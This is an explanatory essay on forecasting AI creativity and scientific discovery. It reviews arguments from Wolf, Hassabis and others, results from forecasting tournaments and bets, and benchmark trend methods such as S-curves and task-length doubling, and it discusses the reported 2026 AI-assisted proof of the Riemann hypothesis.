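In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, worries that even a model with new problem-solving abilities might never ask an original question. He was responding to a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had excelled at school because he could see where his teachers were heading, but when he began a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent much that wasn't already in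 a book.

Wolf argues that exams reward people for giving expected answers, while breakthroughs come from people who question what everyone else accepts. Copernicus, for example, proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun against nearly everything he had been taught. If developers train and test models like students preparing for exams, Wolf expects them to get "a country of yes-men on servers".

He also wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The 2026 proofs have made that claim out of date, but they don't refute his main argument, because he had expected AI to write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians and would not have counted it as a paradigm shift. He took the same view of "move 37", a famously surprising move by a Go-playing program, which he considered a top student's answer to a question set by the rules. According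 to Fortune (2025), he said that inventing a game like Go would be the bigger challenge.

The main weakness of Wolf's argument as a forecast is that his standard excludes nearly all human researchers. He estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year. He calls most other progress noise, but new drugs and theorems are valuable even when they don't change a field's basic ideas. His story about school is also only one person's experience, and plenty of excellent students become excellent researchers.

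The description of language models as "yes-men" has also become less accurate, since GPT-5.5 did not go along with most of MathArena's false statements. But noticing that a user's statement is false is much easier than noticing that a whole field has made a mistake.

A model would seriously weaken Wolf's argument if, given only a broad subject, it posed a question that specialists had overlooked but then adopted and found fruitful for years. Proving an existing conjecture, however famous, would not weaken the argument. First Proof's organizers said they had no concrete way to test for the discovery of conjectures and frameworks, so this kind of evidence will probably emerge slowly, from the history of a field.

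### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says success would show that the system had artificial general intelligence. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that solving a conjecture isn't enough and that AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

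*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to explain why a model might fail at creative work. Models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, which derives conclusions from premises. Zahavy argues that they lack abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Einstein had few observations to find a pattern in, so on this view he first had to jump to new premises.

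The test is hard to run fairly for two reasons:

- **Too little text.** A model limited to old writing may be too weak for its failure to mean much. *Talkie-1930*, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on nineteenth- and early twentieth-century text, scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026) after instruction training. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.
- **Leaks from the future.** A modern introduction to an old book could give away the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text generally kept to their cutoff dates, but the checks could not rule out leaks.

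A 1911 cutoff also helps the model a great deal. By then Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and predicted that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would already have the question and part of the answer. Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim but weaker evidence against Wolf's, because Einstein had already posed the question. An earlier cutoff, such as 1904, would better test Wolf's claim.

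In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask current models to reconstruct the solutions. This costs much less than training a model on old text, but the model may recognize a disguised problem, and whoever writes the puzzle has already decided which features of the original problem matter.

### Is creativity in the product or the process?

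Some critics would not call a model creative even if it passed Hassabis's test. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist view, in which creativity depends only on whether the result is new, surprising and valuable, from an ontological view, in which it also depends on how the result came about. On the ontological view, creativity involves motivation, perception and learning, as well as a creator who responds to a culture and influences it. They conclude that agents already have some functionalist creativity but lack important parts of the ontological kind.

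On the process view, creative work requires motives and experiences of one's own, and a program that predicts tokens has neither. Defenders of the product view reply that a theorem is just as new and useful whoever or whatever proved it. People who want to know whether AI will find new drugs or theories therefore don't need to settle whether it has motives. If the process view is only a claim about what "creativity" means, no discovery could prove it wrong. Evidence that a model had lasting aims of its own and revised its work to pursue them would count against the claim that models lack the right process.

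Franceschelli and Musolesi also draw a conclusion about products, which is easier to test. They argue that an agent can't break with the existing understanding of a subject, because it chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next. But they allow an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from human patterns. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could have this effect, because it rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not a person would have written it. An agent that founded a new field would refute their conclusion, even if it worked by predicting tokens.

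The process also matters to forecasters who care only about results. Suppose two systems find the same new material, one by testing a billion formulas and the other by working out why a class of materials behaves as it does. The products are equally creative on the functionalist view, but the second system is much more likely to succeed on a problem where nobody can test a billion candidates.

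## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters have made dated, numerical predictions about AI progress for long enough that we can check their accuracy. Since 2021, AI systems have usually reached test scores earlier than predicted, sometimes by years. Forecasts about whole jobs and professions have more often predicted change too early. A forecast of creative work can make both errors, because it uses test scores to predict something much broader.

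### A contest with prizes

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

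| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had also given probabilities for a range of scores, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of those distributions. But the size of the MATH error depends on timing, because Google happened to publish Minerva's 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

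Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have hurt their forecasts. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for forecasts made without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

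Forecasters did better after this surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Steinhardt had also listed likely sources of improvement, and most of them appeared, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

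Predictions for 2025 were fairly good too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath and a result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. People can forecast AI progress reasonably well over a single year on a benchmark with a recent history of scores.

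### Olympiad gold

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
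| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are closer to one repeated mistake, since faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together. The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions with known answers the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than that rule.

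The best-known disagreement about the same medal was between two AI safety researchers. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under contest conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They agreed to measure the winner's credit in bits, using the ratio of the two probabilities:

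if an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky  
if no AI does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky won, but one bit only doubles the weight an observer should give his forecasts relative to Christiano's. Both men had thought the medal unlikely. Christiano wrote beforehand that he had almost no trend to extrapolate and was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Few forecasters say in advance how a result would change their estimates, and doing so makes their reasoning much easier to check.

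A reader of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* doubted that the medal would mean much, arguing that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning a contest. The abilities may differ, but OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture only ten months after the 2025 olympiad.

### An economist bets on exam grades

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of Caplan's midterms by January 30, 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan started from his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

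About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A started at 60, and only three students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. He did not concede, because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, but GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on a midterm from fall 2023, where an A started at 50 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

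It is sensible to start from a base rate, but forecasters have to update it on evidence, because someone who never does will be right about most technologies but wrong about every important one. Suppose 5% of new technologies live up to their promises, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a jump from a D to an A on an exam in three months is ten times as likely for a technology that will deliver as for one that won't, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%.

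One professor's exams are a narrow basis for a forecast. In the spring of 2023, an economist at the University of Rochester gave GPT-4 nine questions from his own finals and awarded it 4 points out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. A forecast based on that exam alone would have favored skeptics of language models.

### Forecasts that came too early

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, presented four predictions he had made with Allen Newell for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Even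 if that counts as an important theorem, the prediction took almost forty years to come true instead of ten. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which they still cannot.

Some later forecasts failed in a similar way. The Todai Robot project's 2021 target for passing the University of Tokyo's exam was about four years too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because software would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals still had a shortage of radiologists in 2025. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, so a hospital can't replace radiologists with software that does only that.

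Predictions of productivity have also been too high. In 2025 the research group METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who expected AI tools to cut their task times by 24%. They took 19% longer when allowed to use the tools. Economists METR surveyed had predicted a 39% reduction. The trial covered only the tools of early 2025, but people clearly overestimated the practical value of systems that were scoring well on coding tests.

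Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on what counts as research. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes predictions for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Forecasters expected models to close most of the gap to the best human performance during 2025. A model had passed the median human expert partway through the year, and Epoch AI later judged the forecast basically right. On open-ended research, the specialists who tested agents on two unpublished AI papers gave each agent's paper a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and reviewers rejected both. This was only a mild disappointment, because the forecast implied a 49% chance of two rejections (0.7²) if the outcomes were independent.

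Overoptimism isn't limited to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Some failed predictions about the AI business have also come from skeptics. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet at odds that implied a 16.67% chance of a crash by the end of 2026. A crash required two of three conditions, one of which was annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the other two conditions were equally far from being met.

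A success rate calculated from these hits and misses would be misleading, because people remember Simon's and Hinton's predictions for failing so visibly. Steinhardt's contest and the institute's tournament are better evidence, since their organizers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. But most of those questions were about things that are easy to measure, so the results are more informative about test scores than about jobs or discoveries.

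### Fitting an S-curve

A test score can't rise above 100%, so progress on a benchmark often follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Forecasters can straighten the curve by converting the share of correct answers, p, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 97.6% has 3.71. If the log-odds rise by the same amount every month, the score follows an S-curve.

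On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In log-odds, it rose 6.65 over 14 months, or 0.475 a month. A logistic curve through these two points passes 50% after 2.94 / 0.475 = 6.2 months, in January 2026.

This calculation was easy only because both endpoints were known. Two months after the launch, a forecaster could not have told this curve from a much slower one. At a rate of 0.475 a month, the score would have been 12.0% by then, and at 0.3 a month it would have been 8.8%, a difference of one or two questions on a test of fifty. But the slower curve reaches only 78% after 14 months and takes 22 months to reach 97.6%.

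An S-curve can also fit two scores perfectly whatever happened between them, so only the intermediate scores could show whether progress was this steady. Epoch revised the question set between the two scores, but small errors would barely change the midpoint. If the final score should have been 95%, the midpoint would move only to seven months.

The best MATH score at the time of the 2021 contest was 6.9%, so the forecasters' prediction of 12.7% implied a rise of 0.67 in log-odds. The actual rise was 2.61, almost four times as much.

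Forecasters can use an S-curve to estimate when a test will stop being hard, but they can't fit one to work that has no score, such as developing new theories. A new theory doesn't go from 40% correct one year to 60% the next, and nobody knows how many valuable theories there are to find.

### Task lengths, several benchmarks and task demands

METR tries to avoid the ceiling at 100% by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. If the trend continues, then after t months

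task length = starting length × 2^(t/7)

If the length of tasks that models can complete starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours after 21 months and 167 hours, a month of full-time work, after about 52 months. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach 167 hours after about 30 months, almost two years sooner, so the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of the recent trend.

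The main doubt is whether a month of research requires the same skills as an hour of programming. The agents that wrote the two rejected AI papers handled the engineering but chose weak experiments. Tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check require little of the judgment needed to choose good experiments.

Forecasters can also combine several benchmarks. One way is to give each model an ability a and each benchmark a difficulty d, and to assume that

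expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model with an ability of 2 would score 88% on a test with a difficulty of 0 and 12% on one with a difficulty of 4. A later model with an ability of 4 would score 98% and 50%. The gap between them is 10 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one, so forecasters can still measure ability with harder tests after models saturate the easier ones. They then extend the trend in ability, which is less noisy than scores on any single test.

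Assuming that one number describes a model works fairly well for exams and mathematics. But the models that did best on MMLU-Pro tended to give less varied answers to open questions, which a forecast based on a single rising ability would get wrong.

Researchers led by the University of Cambridge published a method called ADeLe in *Nature* in April 2026. It uses 18 dimensions instead of one number. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers rate how unusual each task is and how much it demands of abilities such as attention and reasoning. They then build a profile of a model's strengths from the tasks it has tried, and compare a new task's demands with that profile to predict whether the model will succeed. A model strong in knowledge but weak in reasoning should manage a question about a well-known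 law and fail one about how three laws interact.

This explains some contradictory findings about whether models can reason. Tests with the same label can require very different amounts of reasoning, so a model may pass one and fail another. ADeLe is also more useful than a plain score for forecasting creativity, because it deals with transfer to unfamiliar tasks. But a profile describes an existing model, so forecasters still have to guess how the next model's will differ. Building a profile also requires tasks with known successes and failures, which are scarce for original research.

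### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

Bowman (2023) argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that progress is often uneven, whereas all these methods assume it is fairly smooth. Developers can predict very accurately how well a larger model will guess the next token. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by extending a trend from small models that used about 0.1% of the resources. But specific skills, including arithmetic, often appeared abruptly. A model would consistently fail at a task, while one trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale would do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Bowman compared investing in a new model to "buying a mystery box" because its specific skills are hard to predict.

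In a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
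|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden new ability in the second. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much less sudden.

The reply convincingly explains many graphs, but it only partly defends forecasting. Someone who needs a correct proof doesn't care that the previous model got most of the steps right. To predict the success, a forecaster would have to find a measure that gives partial credit and track it beforehand. Olympiad problems allow this to some extent, because graders can assess how far a failed proof got. There is no agreed way to give partial credit for a new theory, so even smooth progress toward one could go unnoticed until a model succeeds.

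### The Riemann hypothesis

Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published in Scientific American on August 12, 2026, reported that Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis but could not prove the hypothesis itself. Alpöge released the proof 100 days later.

Few forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days beforehand. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Terence Tao had said a month earlier that people and AI would probably solve the problem together around 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably earlier than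 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A central estimate of 2035 also leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so the result was less surprising than the nine-year gap suggests.

Claude did no better when someone asked it about a 40-day window. It gave a probability of 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz reports that Claude later identified its biggest error as not considering that the question itself might be a sign that the proof already existed.

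The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Someone who checked the evidence every three months could have missed the whole episode.

Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise like this. Within about a week, the chance on betting markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The problem asks whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The rise multiplied the odds by about 19, which is justified only if the Riemann proof was about 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz thinks the new estimate is too high and the old one was too low.

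The proof also prompted bolder predictions. Häggström expects that within months the best AIs may be good enough at AI research to start a spiral of self-improvement, because that research has much in common with mathematics. Unlike most warnings, this one can be checked soon. Models did poorly when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training method, which makes his forecast less likely but doesn't refute it, because those models were weaker than the one that produced the proof.

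### What mathematicians expect

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, October 5, 2026) predicted that AI would uncover a large amount of highly interesting mathematics in the immediate future. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts the next day. The paper's longer-term forecast, that mathematicians will turn from competing for results to understanding and explaining them, will take years to test.

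Many mathematicians expect to keep the creative part of the work. Later that month, a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences predicted that human expertise would remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas, according to a summary quoted by Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. Within three weeks, the prediction about key ideas was in doubt, because by Alpöge's account Claude supplied at least one of the crucial ideas in the Riemann proof. Alpöge did choose the 167-year-old problem and the general approach, which is more consistent with the prediction about questions.

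*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, also cites "mathematical taste", the ability to recognize a problem worth solving, as a reason for hope. It suggests that it may take another five to seven years before students respond to worse career prospects by avoiding graduate school.

People already in graduate school have started to reconsider much sooner. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. More than three quarters said AI had made them less motivated to do research, according to DeepTech.

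The survey spread through department email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say that it is not rigorous data collection. A fall from 95% to 90% also counts the same as a decision to leave. However, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in Understanding AI, reports that many of the more than 20 people interviewed in Philadelphia that summer, from students to prominent professors, were optimistic.

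Neither group has a proven record of predicting AI, and several of the survey's respondents said that nobody could. One thought AI might reduce the demand for mathematicians, but found it equally plausible that demand would grow because the field would need more people to keep up with AI. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
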